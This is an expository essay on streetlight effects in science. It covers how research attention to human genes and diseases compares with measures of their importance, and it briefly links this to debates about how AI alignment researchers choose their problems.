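# Streetlight effects in biomedical and behavioural science, and what they teach AI alignment research

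## What a streetlight effect is and how it can be shown

A streetlight effect occurs when research attention follows ease of study more closely than importance. Attention means the effort researchers spend on a topic, which analysts usually measure by counting publications or adding up grant money. The name comes from a joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a street lamp. When they don't find them, the policeman asks whether the man is sure he dropped them there. The man says he dropped them in the park but is looking under the lamp because the light is better.

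Early versions of the joke about a drunk searching under a streetlight had no drunk. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, in which a man crawls about Copley Square around midnight looking for a $2 bill that he lost on Atlantic Avenue. O'Toole also lists a 1932 version without a drunk and a version with one from a 1945 joke dictionary. In an undated Persian story, the folk character Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and searches for it in the yard. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the joke to criticise research methods. He thought that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much of the work in the behavioural sciences.

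Researchers disagree about what causes the streetlight effect. Khurana's *Streetlight Effects* (2023), a book chapter on how scientists choose what to study, treats it as a psychological bias. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) presents an economic model in which the pattern appears even though nobody is biased. Once everyone can see that one option is decent, each person does better by taking it than by gambling on an unknown one, so nobody produces the information that would have helped the whole group. Because the cause is disputed, it is safer to define the effect by the pattern and leave motives open.

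Searching under the lamp is not always a mistake. The Universe of Disco's blog post *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) distinguishes a man who knows he lost his wallet in the dark alley from one who has no idea where he lost it. The first is fooling himself if he searches under the lamp, but the second does well to start where he can see, as long as he is prepared to search the alley later. Scientists are mostly in the second man's position, so a charge of streetlighting needs some independent information about where the answer is.

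### Concentration and misallocation

In many fields, a few objects of study get most of the work. Counting papers is enough to show this concentration. Misallocation is the stronger claim that some objects get more work than their importance warrants and others get less. Only misallocation can amount to a streetlight effect. If a handful of genes caused most disease, it would be reasonable for most papers to study them. Dunham (2018), a genomics researcher, concedes in the commentary *Human genes* that the skew would not matter if scientists knew they were studying the right genes. To show misallocation, an analyst must compare the count with an importance benchmark, which is a measure of how much an object matters that does not depend on how much anyone has studied it.

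Diseases make a good illustration, because epidemiologists estimate how much harm a disease does largely without regard to how many papers exist on it. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, sorted 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 by disease, with the help of a language model. They compared each disease category's share of the papers with its share of the world's disability-adjusted life years, the years that people lose to illness, disability or early death. To sum up the mismatch in one number they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

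$$D = \sum_i r_i \ln\frac{r_i}{b_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the share of research that goes to disease $i$ and $b_i$ is that disease's share of the burden. $D$ is zero when the two sets of shares match, and it grows as they part.

An example with two diseases shows how concentration differs from misallocation. If each disease causes half the burden, $D$ is 0 when papers split evenly and about 0.37 when they split 90 to 10. If one disease instead causes 90% of the burden and gets 90% of the papers, $D$ is 0, although the literature is just as concentrated as in the earlier 90 to 10 split. An even split of papers would then give a $D$ of about 0.51, so spreading attention evenly can be a misallocation.

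In the real data, cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases got more than their share of papers, while cardiovascular disease, respiratory infections and the disorders of mothers and newborns got less. The divergence between research and disease burden fell by about half between 1999 and 2019 because the burden of infectious and other communicable diseases shrank. The split of papers between diseases hardly moved. Schmallenbach and colleagues showed this by holding the research shares fixed at their 1999 values and letting only the burden change, which produced almost the same curve. When they held the burden fixed and let research change, the divergence did not fall at all. So a measure of misallocation can improve without any researcher changing topic.

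The choice of benchmark is also open to argument. Schmallenbach and colleagues state that they rely on a normative principle, that research should follow burden. This principle can be doubted in particular cases, because a disease may do great harm but offer no promising line of work, or may already have a cheap cure that health services fail to deliver. One way to guard against a bad benchmark is to try several. *The persistence of very low correlations* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) compared the funding that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave to 27 diseases with five measures of burden, including deaths, new cases and years of life lost. It reports R² values below 0.03, meaning that burden accounted for less than 3% of the variation in funding. With HIV/AIDS left out, the highest R² was still only 0.1.

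Even when a misallocation of research is well measured, ease of study may not be the cause. In Schmallenbach and colleagues' data, the diseases with more than their share of papers tend to be those that mostly affect North America, Europe and Oceania, where most of the research happens. This suggests that the imbalance depends on who does and pays for the research. Demonstrating a streetlight effect therefore also requires a measure of how easy each topic is to study, and biology has unusually many such measures.

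### Some biology, and the five cases

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell reads as an instruction. The most relevant genes here are protein-coding genes, which carry instructions for making proteins, long chains of smaller molecules that fold into particular shapes. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, such as speeding up chemical reactions, passing signals along and holding structures together. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Dunham estimates that just under 16,000 other human genes do not code for proteins, though this number is less certain. The best-known counts of research attention leave these genes out.

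A missing or overactive protein can cause illness, and most drugs work by binding to a protein and changing what it does. The molecule a drug acts on is called its target. Chemists call a protein druggable if they expect existing kinds of drug molecule to bind to it and alter it. They judge this partly by whether the protein belongs to a family that has already produced successful targets. According to Dunham, about 3,000 human proteins belong to such families.

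A model organism is a species that biologists study in depth because it is convenient, expecting the findings to hold for other species. Mice, fruit flies, yeast and a small worm are the usual examples. Biologists expect findings to carry over because these species share ancestors with others, including humans. Many human genes have a homologous gene in the mouse, meaning one descended from the same ancestral gene, and scientists can remove or alter it in a living mouse, which they cannot do in a person. Hoelzemann and colleagues point out that a human gene is therefore cheaper to study if mice share it.

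Human genes are the best-measured case of a streetlight effect. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found a 13-fold gap in attention between the most and least studied genes, while the most studied were only three to five times as likely to show genetic signs of importance. One such sign comes from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which scan many people's genomes for variants that are more common in those with a given disease or trait. These scans are a good benchmark because they cover the genome whether or not anyone has written about a gene. Stoeger and colleagues also look at NIH funding as a proxy for importance, but it is a poor benchmark because funding and publications rank genes in nearly the same order (a Spearman correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it mostly duplicates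 the publication count. The genetic comparison is also limited, since no rule determines how many more papers a gene should have if it is three times as likely to matter.

Drug developers make a commercial version of the same choice when they pick targets. They have tended to return to the kinds of protein that earlier drugs targeted, and Hoelzemann and colleagues note that approved drugs target the products of fewer than 10% of human genes. The dispute is over whether better targets lie outside these protein families, or whether the families are familiar because drugs work on them.

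Much preclinical research uses laboratory mice in place of patients because they are small, cheap and quick to breed, and because researchers can buy strains whose members are nearly identical genetically. The worry is that treatments that work in mice often fail in people.

Psychologists have drawn most of their participants from societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD), and often from the students at their own universities. Their papers may still describe the results as facts about people in general.

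In the last case, biologists in many fields long experimented only on male animals, partly because they expected females' hormonal cycles to add noise. Since 2016 the NIH has required grant applicants to account for sex in study design, analysis and reporting, a rule known as sex as a biological variable (SABV).

"Importance" means different things in these cases. With genes and drug targets, researchers choose among thousands of objects and may choose the wrong ones. With mice, Western students and male animals, they study a convenient stand-in for the population they care about, and the stand-in is worth studying to the extent that the results carry over. The benchmark is then the result in that population. External validity is how well a finding holds outside the sample it came from. Predictive validity is how well a result in a test system predicts the result that matters, often given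 as a correlation.

Studying a convenient outcome can mislead researchers in the same way as studying a convenient animal. In Discover magazine, David Freedman describes heart drugs that doctors adopted in the 1980s because heart-attack patients with steady heartbeats were more likely to survive. Cardiologists could measure heart rhythm immediately but had to wait to learn about survival. The drugs did steady the heartbeat, but patients who took them were, on average, a third as likely to survive as those who did not. Freedman puts the number of deaths at about 56,000 a year.

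### Kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence is a count of the papers or grants devoted to each object of study across a whole literature. Such counts can show with little doubt that research is concentrated, but not whether the concentration is deserved. They also depend on the counting rule. A paper that mentions 100 genes could add one paper to each gene's total or, as Stoeger and colleagues prefer for measuring attention, a hundredth of a paper. Totals also don't show the stage at which researchers drop an object. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) follows genes from laboratory result to published article and places the loss at the write-up.

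Statistical models try to predict attention from measurable properties of what is being studied. If the properties that make a gene easy to work with predict its number of publications better than its links to disease do, ease is a plausible cause of the attention. This evidence is still correlational. For example, a protein that is abundant in many tissues is easier to detect, but it may also matter more to the body.

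Sample audits show which participants and animals a literature studies, as counts do for genes. The auditor takes the papers in a set of journals and records who or what each one studied. The result depends on the choice of journals and on what the papers report (some never state the sex of the animals). An audit can't show whether a different sample would have given a different answer. Side-by-side comparisons test this directly, for example by taking the same measurement in mice and patients or running the same test in several societies. However, they cover only the traits or conditions that someone chose to compare, and a badly matched pair can make a good stand-in look bad.

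Follow-up studies of drug programmes track projects from the choice of target to approval or failure, an outcome that everybody cares about. But they provide little evidence about the proteins that companies ignored, and companies sometimes drop projects for commercial rather than scientific reasons.

Historical tracing works backwards from a useful medicine or discovery to the research that made it possible. It provides the main evidence that deliberately focusing on simple organisms can lead to useful results, and it can show that a discovery did depend on earlier work. But because it starts from successes, it misses convenient research that led nowhere, and it cannot rule out that a different approach would have succeeded sooner.

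Experiments come closest to showing cause. Hoelzemann and colleagues had groups of players choose among options of unknown value, revealed one option's value to some groups in advance, and compared the results. Random assignment removes most rival explanations, but an online game is less realistic because players have no careers to protect or laboratories to equip. Before-and-after evaluations are more realistic because they look at what scientists did once a funder changed its rules or spending. Without a comparison group, they are weak evidence of cause, because the scientists' behaviour may already have been changing.

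| Case | Main evidence | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Human genes | Counts, statistical models, experiments, before-and-after evaluations | Genetic signs of a role in health |
| Drug targets | Follow-up of drug programmes | Success in trials, approval |
| Laboratory mice | Side-by-side comparisons, follow-up into trials | The same measure in patients |
| Western participants | Sample audits, side-by-side comparisons | The same test in other societies |
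| Male-only animals | Sample audits, before-and-after evaluations | Results in females |
| Yeast, worms and flies | Historical tracing | Later medical use |

### Why AI alignment researchers are interested

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is one part of AI safety, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes as also including methods for constraining harmful systems and for inspecting how models work inside. People in the field use the streetlight joke to criticise one another. John Wentworth opens *The Field of AI Alignment* with it and says that the large majority of AI safety researchers work on easy problems instead of ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. One reviewer of the post replied that much of this is researchers rightly prioritising tractable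 problems, and *Look Under the Light Post* argues that when nobody knows where the answer lies, it is reasonable for many people each to search where they have some light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) raises a related worry about policy, warning that a demand for evidence leads to neglect of harms that are hard to study. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that three topics make up 72% of AI safety papers. This shows that research is concentrated, but neither Wentworth nor his reviewers compare a count of this kind with a benchmark of importance. The biomedical and behavioural cases are relevant to the dispute because researchers there have been able to make that comparison.

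## Counting publications: how few human genes get most of the research

Biologists can compare how much a gene is studied with how important it is because public databases link papers to genes. Most counts start from gene2pubmed, a file from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information in which each line pairs a gene with an article in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Indexers at the National Library of Medicine enter some pairs by hand, and the rest come from other public databases. The human part of the file covered 609,633 articles and 24,656 genes when *Tracking human genes along the translational continuum* (Lee, Clyne and colleagues, 2019) used it.

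Many analysts also use PubTator, a program that finds gene names in text. It can process far more text than human indexers can, but it is more likely to mistake another word for a gene. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* therefore counts a gene as a paper's subject only if PubTator finds it in the title or abstract and gene2pubmed also links the gene to the paper.

The analyst then decides which papers to include. Stoeger and colleagues keep original research and exclude reviews, as well as everything in journals where at least half the articles are reviews. Otherwise, they would count the same experiments on a popular gene several times.

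The analyst then divides the credit for each paper among its genes. Stoeger and colleagues split it equally. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, split it by mentions, so if a text names one protein 30 times and another 10 times, the first gets three quarters of a paper and the other gets one quarter. A gene's total attention is the sum of its credits, which the analyst can use to rank the genes and measure how concentrated the attention is.

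### A toy field of ten genes

Suppose a field has ten genes and 100 papers, each about a single gene. The genes have 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 60 papers. The simplest measure of concentration is the share of papers about the most studied few per cent of genes. Here, 60% of the papers are about the top 10% of genes (one gene), and 75% are about the top 20% (two genes).

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, takes the whole ranking into account. It is the average gap between two genes, over all possible pairs, divided by twice the mean:

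$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\bar{x}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|$$

where $n$ is the number of genes, $x_i$ is the number of papers on gene $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean. If the genes are in order from least to most studied, this is the same as

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i} i\,x_i}{n\sum_{i} x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

In the toy field, the sum of each gene's paper count times its rank is 892, so $G = 1784/1000 - 1.1 \approx 0.68$. $G$ would be 0 if every gene had ten papers, and 0.9 if one gene had all 100, which is the highest value possible with ten genes. With thousands of genes, the maximum is very close to 1.

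One measure can change without the other. If the 40 papers on the nine less studied genes were split equally among them, the top gene would still have 60% of the papers, but the Gini coefficient would fall to 0.5.

The Gini coefficient also depends on how a paper's credit is divided among the genes it mentions. Suppose scientists add 20 genome-wide scans to the toy field, and each scan lists all ten genes. If every mention counts as a whole paper, each gene gains 20 papers and the coefficient drops to 0.23, although nobody has looked closely at a neglected gene. If each scan gives a tenth of a paper to each gene, the coefficient drops only to 0.57. The choice matters less in the real literature, where Stoeger and colleagues found that genes' totals under the two rules track each other closely.

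### What the counts show

In Stoeger and colleagues' data, 5% of human protein-coding genes account for half of the publications, while 27% had less than one full paper's worth of credit. How long ago scientists first reported on a gene explains a good deal of its ranking. The 16% of genes already reported on by 1991 account for 49% of the literature of 2015. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally publications are spread across genes, has been constant since 2000, even though the first draft of the human genome came out in 2001 and made it possible in principle to study almost any gene. Papers from NIH grants meant for exploratory or innovative work were about as concentrated as the rest. From the slow growth in the number of genes with papers of their own, Stoeger and colleagues estimated that scientists would need at least fifty years to study all genes sufficiently.

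Lee and colleagues got a similar result from their own count. The top 1% of genes had 23.8% of the publications, the top 5% had 47.2% and the top 10% had 60.4%. They then looked at what happens as research moves closer to patients, using two databases from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One collects studies of genes and health in patients and populations, and the other collects work that evaluates genetic findings for medical use or puts them into practice.

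| Literature | Genes with at least one paper | Share of top 10 genes | Share of top 5% of genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All PubMed papers on human genes | 24,656 | 3.5% | 47.2% |
| Patient and population studies | 11,081 | 12.1% | 70.5% |
| Evaluation and practice | 1,846 | 28.3% | 56.6% |

The share held by the top ten genes rises at each stage, but the share held by the top 5% falls at the last one, because 5% of 1,846 is only 92 genes, while 5% of 11,081 is 554. A figure such as "5% of genes account for half the papers" therefore depends on how many genes the analyst started with, and especially on whether the list includes genes with no papers. The concentration near the clinic is fairly easy to defend, because the top genes there include BRCA1 and BRCA2, and testing them for inherited risk of breast and ovarian cancer has reduced illness and deaths.

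Phan and colleagues' count is more recent and covers full texts where they are available. The Gini coefficient for human proteins was 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022. Over the same period, the median protein's credit rose from 13.7 papers to 34.2, and the mean rose from 143 to 277. These totals include all earlier papers, so they would change slowly even if scientists had changed which proteins they studied. But a protein's total in 2013 closely predicted the credit it gained by 2022 (a Spearman correlation of 0.94), which suggests that scientists mostly kept studying the same proteins.

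The same pattern appears in baker's yeast. *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* uses the same kind of fractional counting and finds that fewer than 4% of yeast genes get about 45% of the literature. The latest human count, *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), found that most genes have between tens and low hundreds of papers, while a few have more than ten thousand.

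### Attention against importance

A Gini coefficient of 0.87 points to misallocation only if importance is less unequal than attention, and on the measures available it is.

Stoeger and colleagues used two genetic signs of a gene's importance. The first is sensitivity to loss-of-function mutations, which disable a gene. If a large sample of people contains far fewer of these mutations in a gene than chance would produce, carriers have presumably tended to die early or have fewer children, so the gene probably does something the body needs. The second sign is a hit in a genome-wide association study (GWAS). Stoeger and colleagues took these hits from a public catalogue and used only those that lie inside a single gene. The most studied genes show these signs three to five times as often as the least studied, but receive 13 times as much attention.

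If scientists had studied genes in proportion to those odds, the favourites would have received three to five times as much attention as the neglected genes. They received between 2.6 and 4.3 times more than that. The exact excess is only a rough figure, because it depends on how one groups the genes. If 5% of genes hold half the papers, the average gene in that group has 19 times as many papers as the average gene outside it.

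Counting hits may understate the importance of the famous genes, because a gene that matters in a dozen diseases counts the same as a gene with a small effect on one trait. The famous genes may be much more than five times as important, which would justify more of the attention they get. Stoeger and colleagues' data give this some support, since the lead of the famous genes was largest for the most reliable associations, which several independent studies of the same trait had found. But this only concerns the top of the ranking, and some genes at the bottom look neglected however importance is measured. The gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but until shortly before 2018 no one had followed it up. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that 44% of the genes that an NIH programme listed as promising targets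 for Alzheimer's disease had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease.

Eswaran and colleagues compared research attention with a different benchmark, how strongly evolution has preserved each gene. They matched human genes with their rhesus macaque counterparts and divided the rate of mutations that change the protein by the rate of mutations that leave it the same. A low ratio means that natural selection has removed most changes, presumably because they were harmful. The median ratio was 0.077 for the 500 most studied genes and about 1.7 times as high, 0.131, for a random sample of genes ranked below 10,000th. The most studied genes are again more important on average, but the difference looks modest next to the difference in papers. However, this benchmark partly measures ease of study, since a well-preserved gene is more likely to have a usable counterpart in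 the mouse.

We can also judge the allocation by what the extra papers produced. Phan and colleagues measured how much biologists had recorded about each protein's function in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do, giving more weight to specific descriptions than to vague ones. The attention a protein had in 2013 hardly predicted how much scientists added by 2022 about its molecular function (a correlation of 0.11) or its role in larger biological processes (0.05). This is consistent with diminishing returns on the popular proteins, but the evidence is weak because the Gene Ontology leaves out a protein's role in disease, and curators enter findings a median of four years after publication.

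### Research effort against the burden of disease

The same comparison works for diseases, and in one respect it works better, because analysts can add up the years of life lost to illness and early death and calculate each disease's share of the harm. The genetic signs only show how likely a gene is to matter.

The NIH has been advised for decades to take disease burden into account. Carter and Gevorkian recount that in the 1990s Congress ordered a review of how the agency sets its priorities, which recommended giving more weight to burden. According to *Comparing Pediatric Dermatology Research Funded by the US National Institutes of Health*, a 1999 study found that burden explained 39% of the variation in funding between diseases, and a later study found 33% for 2006. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* reports 29% for 46 diseases in 2019. The studies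 may have covered different diseases, so these figures don't show a clear trend, but they don't suggest that the advice worked. In the 2019 data, a disease with twice the burden of another got about 46% more money.

The best predictor of a disease's funding in 2019 was its funding in 2008, which alone explained 88% of the variation. Adding disease burden and health spending to the model raised this only to 89%. Similarly, a protein's past papers predict its future ones. Carter and Gevorkian found only very low correlations between funding and burden, which suggests that the measured relationship depends partly on the choice of diseases and method.

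Schmallenbach and colleagues checked whether research worldwide follows disease burden after a delay, since scientists need time to retrain and win grants. They found no sign of this with lags of up to ten years. Basic and clinical research were equally unresponsive. Covid-19 was the exception. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis made up 3% of disease-specific papers in 2019 and 12 to 14% in the next two years, while their share of the world's disease burden rose from about 8% to 16%. So scientists can change topic quickly in an emergency that also brings new money.

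Eye disease shows why a gap between papers and burden is not always a mistake. According to *Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021*, cataract and refractive disorders such as short sight cause 90.1% of the burden from the five conditions it covers but get 53.0% of the papers. Glaucoma and macular degeneration cause 9.0% of the burden and get 45.8% of the papers. Per year of healthy life lost, they get nearly nine times as much research as cataract and refractive disorders. Glasses correct short sight and surgery cures cataract, but glaucoma and macular degeneration have no cure, so research may have more to offer people with those diseases. A better benchmark would be the burden that new research could remove, but that is much harder to estimate.

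### Errors in the counts and the benchmarks

Gene names cause some of the errors. The breast cancer gene ERBB2 is also called HER2 and neu, so a program that misses a synonym will undercount it. The gene for the enzyme catalase has the symbol CAT, so a program that reads every "CAT" as catalase will overcount it. Requiring two databases to agree, as *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* does, removes many false matches but also some true ones. Most counts also rely on titles and abstracts, so they miss genes that appear only in the body of a paper.

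A paper can also mention a protein without being about it. Doctors measure albumin and C-reactive protein in routine blood tests, and Phan and colleagues found that such proteins are often mentioned in clinical reports that add nothing to what biologists know about their function. Before comparing attention with knowledge, they removed 109 of these proteins, along with CD4 and TNF, which each had more than 70,000 papers' worth of credit. Counts that include these proteins will overstate how much research the top-ranked proteins get.

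Some of the papers are fake. Paper mills are businesses that sell manuscripts, or places on their author lists, to people who need publications. Byrne, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, describe a check of more than 11,700 articles for whether the short DNA or RNA sequences in them match the genes that the authors claimed to study. At least one sequence did not match in 712 articles. Some of these may be honest errors, but others are hard to explain that way, such as a sequence that matches no human gene. Byrne and colleagues also found 204 retracted cancer papers whose retraction notices mentioned a paper mill, an undisclosed third party or a sale, and 167 of them had human genes in their titles. A fake paper about one gene adds a full paper to that gene's count. A few fakes make no difference to a gene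 with thousands of papers, but they could double the apparent attention to a gene with five.

The benchmarks have their own biases. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* found that the median GWAS hit was better studied than 75% of genes, and that longer genes have more GWAS associations. A long gene has more places where a variant can fall, so it may turn up more often without mattering more. Expert-compiled lists of disease genes are worse because, as Eswaran and colleagues point out, heavily studied genes collect more disease links over time. If a benchmark favours well-known genes, it overstates their importance. The true lead of the most studied genes would then be smaller than three to five times, and the misallocation worse than Stoeger and colleagues estimated. Scoring hits as yes or no biases the estimate the other way, and the available data aren't enough to tell which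 error is larger. Sensitivity to loss-of-function mutations is the safer of the two signs of importance, because the large sequencing projects behind it read every gene in the same people, whether or not anyone has written about it. However, a very short gene may have too few possible mutations for a shortage to be noticeable.

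## Why some genes are studied and others are not

Publication counts show that scientists concentrate on a few genes, but not why. Popular genes may be easier to study, they may matter more to health, or scientists may keep working on the genes they know. Stoeger and colleagues tested whether ease matters by checking how well they could predict a gene's number of publications from its physical and biological properties alone.

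### Predicting publications from a gene's properties

Stoeger and colleagues collected 430 features of each gene, and 12,948 genes had a value for every feature. Some features come from the DNA sequence, such as the gene's length and the make-up of its protein. Others come from genome-wide experiments, such as measurements of how much RNA each tissue makes from the gene. A cell copies a gene into RNA before it builds the protein, so the amount of RNA shows how active the gene is. None of the features contain information about papers, funding or disease.

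They fed these features to a gradient-boosting model, a common machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The first tree might separate genes that are active in the brain from those that are not, and predict more papers for the active ones. The second tree then splits the genes to reduce the errors the first one left, and so on for 300 trees. The model predicts the logarithm of the number of papers, so that a handful of genes with thousands of papers don't dominate the fit.

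A model like this can fit its training data closely without learning anything that applies to other genes. Stoeger and colleagues therefore trained it on a random 90% of the genes and used it to predict the other 10%. They repeated this at least 400 times with new random splits and took the median prediction for each gene, so every prediction came from models that had not been trained on that gene.

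The predicted and actual rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.64, so the features account for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variation in the genes' ranks. With only the 15 most useful features, the correlation was still 0.61. Six of these 15 measure how much RNA or protein cells make from the gene and in how many tissues. Four measure how poorly people or cells tolerate mutations in it. The rest are the length of the gene and of its RNA, the protein's positive charge, how strongly the protein repels water, and whether it carries a tag that sends it into the compartment where cells process proteins for export. Biologists had suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional laboratory methods.

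| What the model predicts | What the model uses | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 15 features | 0.61 |
| Publications | 430 features | 0.64 |
| Publications | 430 features and the year of the first paper on the human gene | 0.75 |
| Publications | 430 features and the years of the first papers on homologous genes | 0.81 |
| Publications | 430 features and the number of papers on homologous genes | 0.87 |
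| NIH money | Features and the years of the first papers on homologous genes | 0.70 |
| NIH money | The same, plus links to disease | 0.73 |
| NIH money | Links to disease only | 0.43 |

The biggest improvement came from homologous genes in other species. If biologists have written a lot about the mouse version of a gene, they have nearly always written a lot about the human version too. Human genes with no known counterpart in another species get significantly fewer papers.

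The same approach predicted how the NIH's money was spread across genes. Stoeger and colleagues divided each project's funding equally among its papers and then among the genes in each paper. The resulting funding figure nearly duplicates the publication count, so the 0.70 is not really a second, independent success. They also gave the model 3,176 features that record known links between genes and diseases. On their own, these predicted funding much less well than the properties that make a gene easy to study, even though well-studied genes tend to collect disease links, which should have helped the disease-only model.

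### Why prediction does not prove cause

Some of the features, such as a protein's abundance, may predict attention because they are signs of a gene's importance. This is even clearer for the four features that measure tolerance of mutations, since Stoeger and colleagues use sensitivity to mutations as a benchmark of importance elsewhere in the same paper. The correlation of 0.64 therefore reflects both how easy genes are to study and how important they are, and the model cannot separate the two.

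Reverse causation is less of a worry for the basic features, because studying a gene doesn't change its length or its protein's charge. It is a serious worry for the 0.87, because the number of papers on a mouse gene is itself a measure of attention, and scientists who become interested in a human gene often go on to study it in mice. Stoeger and colleagues have some evidence that animal research influenced research on human genes. Papers that reported a human gene for the first time were unusually likely to cite work on other species. Even so, a model that uses attention to mouse genes to predict attention to human genes can't explain why those genes drew attention in the first place.

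The model also omits the third of officially named protein-coding genes that lacked at least one feature, often because experiments had not detected their RNA or protein. These genes had fewer papers, and many of them matter most to the question. The 0.64 applies only to the other, better-documented two thirds.

The prediction also fails for some individual genes. Genes whose RNA is undetectable in most adult tissues usually have few papers. TERT is one of these genes, but biologists have studied it heavily because its absence keeps cells from multiplying too much. Conversely, IPO9 and ANKRD52 remain mostly uncharacterised, even though their features place them in a group of well-studied genes that are sensitive to mutations and easy to experiment on.

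### Where understudied genes drop out

Before a gene has a literature, an experiment has to flag it, the scientists who ran the experiment have to write about it, and other scientists have to follow it up. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) looked for the stage at which understudied genes drop out.

Richardson and colleagues used genome-wide association studies (GWAS) and three other kinds of experiment that test thousands of genes at once. Gene-expression studies compare how active genes are in two conditions, such as healthy and diseased tissue. CRISPR screens use a gene-editing technique to disable genes one by one and see what changes in the cell. In protein-binding studies, scientists pull one protein out of a cell and identify whatever is stuck to it. Richardson's team took each study's hits (the genes that stood out)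 from public databases and checked which ones were named in its title or abstract. They did the same for later papers that cited each study.

| Kind of experiment | Studies | Hits | Hits named in the study's title or abstract | Hits named in the title or abstract of a citing paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 148 | 18,295 | 161 | 692 |
| CRISPR screens | 15 | 9,268 | 18 | 19 |
| Protein binding | 296 | 7,919 | 311 | 407 |
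| GWAS | 450 | 1,043 | 413 | 319 |

Most of the drop from 18,295 genes to 161 is unavoidable. An abstract has room for only a few genes, and 161 genes across 148 studies is about one each. The hit list also includes nearly all human protein-coding genes, because almost every gene changed its activity in at least one experiment. A reviewer of *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* pointed out the limited space in abstracts, and Richardson and colleagues added it to their list of limitations.

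The genes that scientists chose to name are better evidence. Outside GWAS, the hits had received about as much earlier research as human genes in general, so the experiments were not missing little-studied genes. But the hits named in a title or abstract came disproportionately from the most studied 20% of genes. The shift was smaller in GWAS, where the median hit was already better studied than 75% of genes and the median hit named in a title or abstract was better studied than 85%. Papers that cited these studies mostly named genes that were equally well studied or slightly less so, so most of the narrowing toward well-studied genes happens before other scientists get involved.

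The same reviewer suggested that scientists may name a famous gene to show that their experiment worked, because readers will trust a screen that finds what they expect. Richardson and colleagues agreed that this was plausible. The preference for popular genes remained when they repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen gene per title or abstract. This addresses the concern that a few papers with long lists of genes distort the result, but it doesn't rule out the reviewer's explanation, because the randomly chosen gene could still be the famous one.

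The study also doesn't show exactly when scientists drop a gene. The published paper would look the same whether they never considered the gene or spent a year on it without getting a usable result. Richardson and colleagues call their analysis correlative and suggest a controlled trial in which abstracts would name randomly chosen hits. Such a trial would show whether a mention is enough to get other scientists interested in a gene.

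Richardson and colleagues searched the literature for explanations of why scientists neglect some genes and found 45 that they could test with data. Of these, 33 had a statistically significant association with which genes were selected in at least one of the four kinds of experiment. For example, scientists running gene-expression studies were about four times as likely to name a hit if chemists already had a compound that affects it. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether the repository Addgene stocked a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to put a gene into cells) for the gene. The most informative numerical factor was how many papers the gene already had.

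Many of the 33 factors are correlated, so one underlying difference between genes could produce several of the associations. Some factors may also result from research attention. Richardson and colleagues suspect that plasmids are available for popular genes because many laboratories study those genes and make plasmids for them. Plasmids made for past research could still encourage more of it, but the association can't show how much.

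### A tool for choosing hits

Richardson and colleagues used the list of factors to build a free desktop program, Find My Understudied Genes (FMUG). A scientist pastes in the hits from an experiment and sets filters that suit the laboratory, such as whether a gene has a counterpart in a particular animal or whether there is good evidence that it makes a protein. One filter can pick out genes that other fields have studied but nobody has connected with the scientist's disease. As the scientist changes the filters, the program shows how many papers there are on the original genes and on the remaining ones, so the scientist can notice a preference for well-studied genes before choosing which to pursue. The gene list never leaves the scientist's computer, which matters to scientists who fear being scooped.

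Richardson and colleagues used an early prototype of their tool on genes whose activity changes with age, and it led them to *Sfpq*, which nobody had studied in ageing. The gene becomes less active in ageing mice. Other scientists had shown that cells need it to copy long genes into RNA, so Richardson and colleagues guessed that long genes in general would become less active with age. Data from several species supported this, and they published the result in December 2022. Two other groups published similar findings in the next three months, which suggests that the finding was real but also that people could reach it without the tool. One success by the people who built the tool can't show how well it would work for others. Testing that would require comparing the choices of scientists who used it with those of scientists who did not.

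### Whether attention follows importance

The most reassuring explanation for the imbalance is that scientists have mostly found the genes that matter. Eswaran and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence for this. As the comparison with macaques showed, natural selection has preserved the most studied genes more strictly than the little-studied ones. Cells also make more RNA from the most studied genes, with a median of 21.1 transcripts per million for the top 500, compared with 5.5 for a random sample of genes ranked below 10,000th. The little-studied genes were more likely to be active in only a few tissues and to have arisen recently in evolution.

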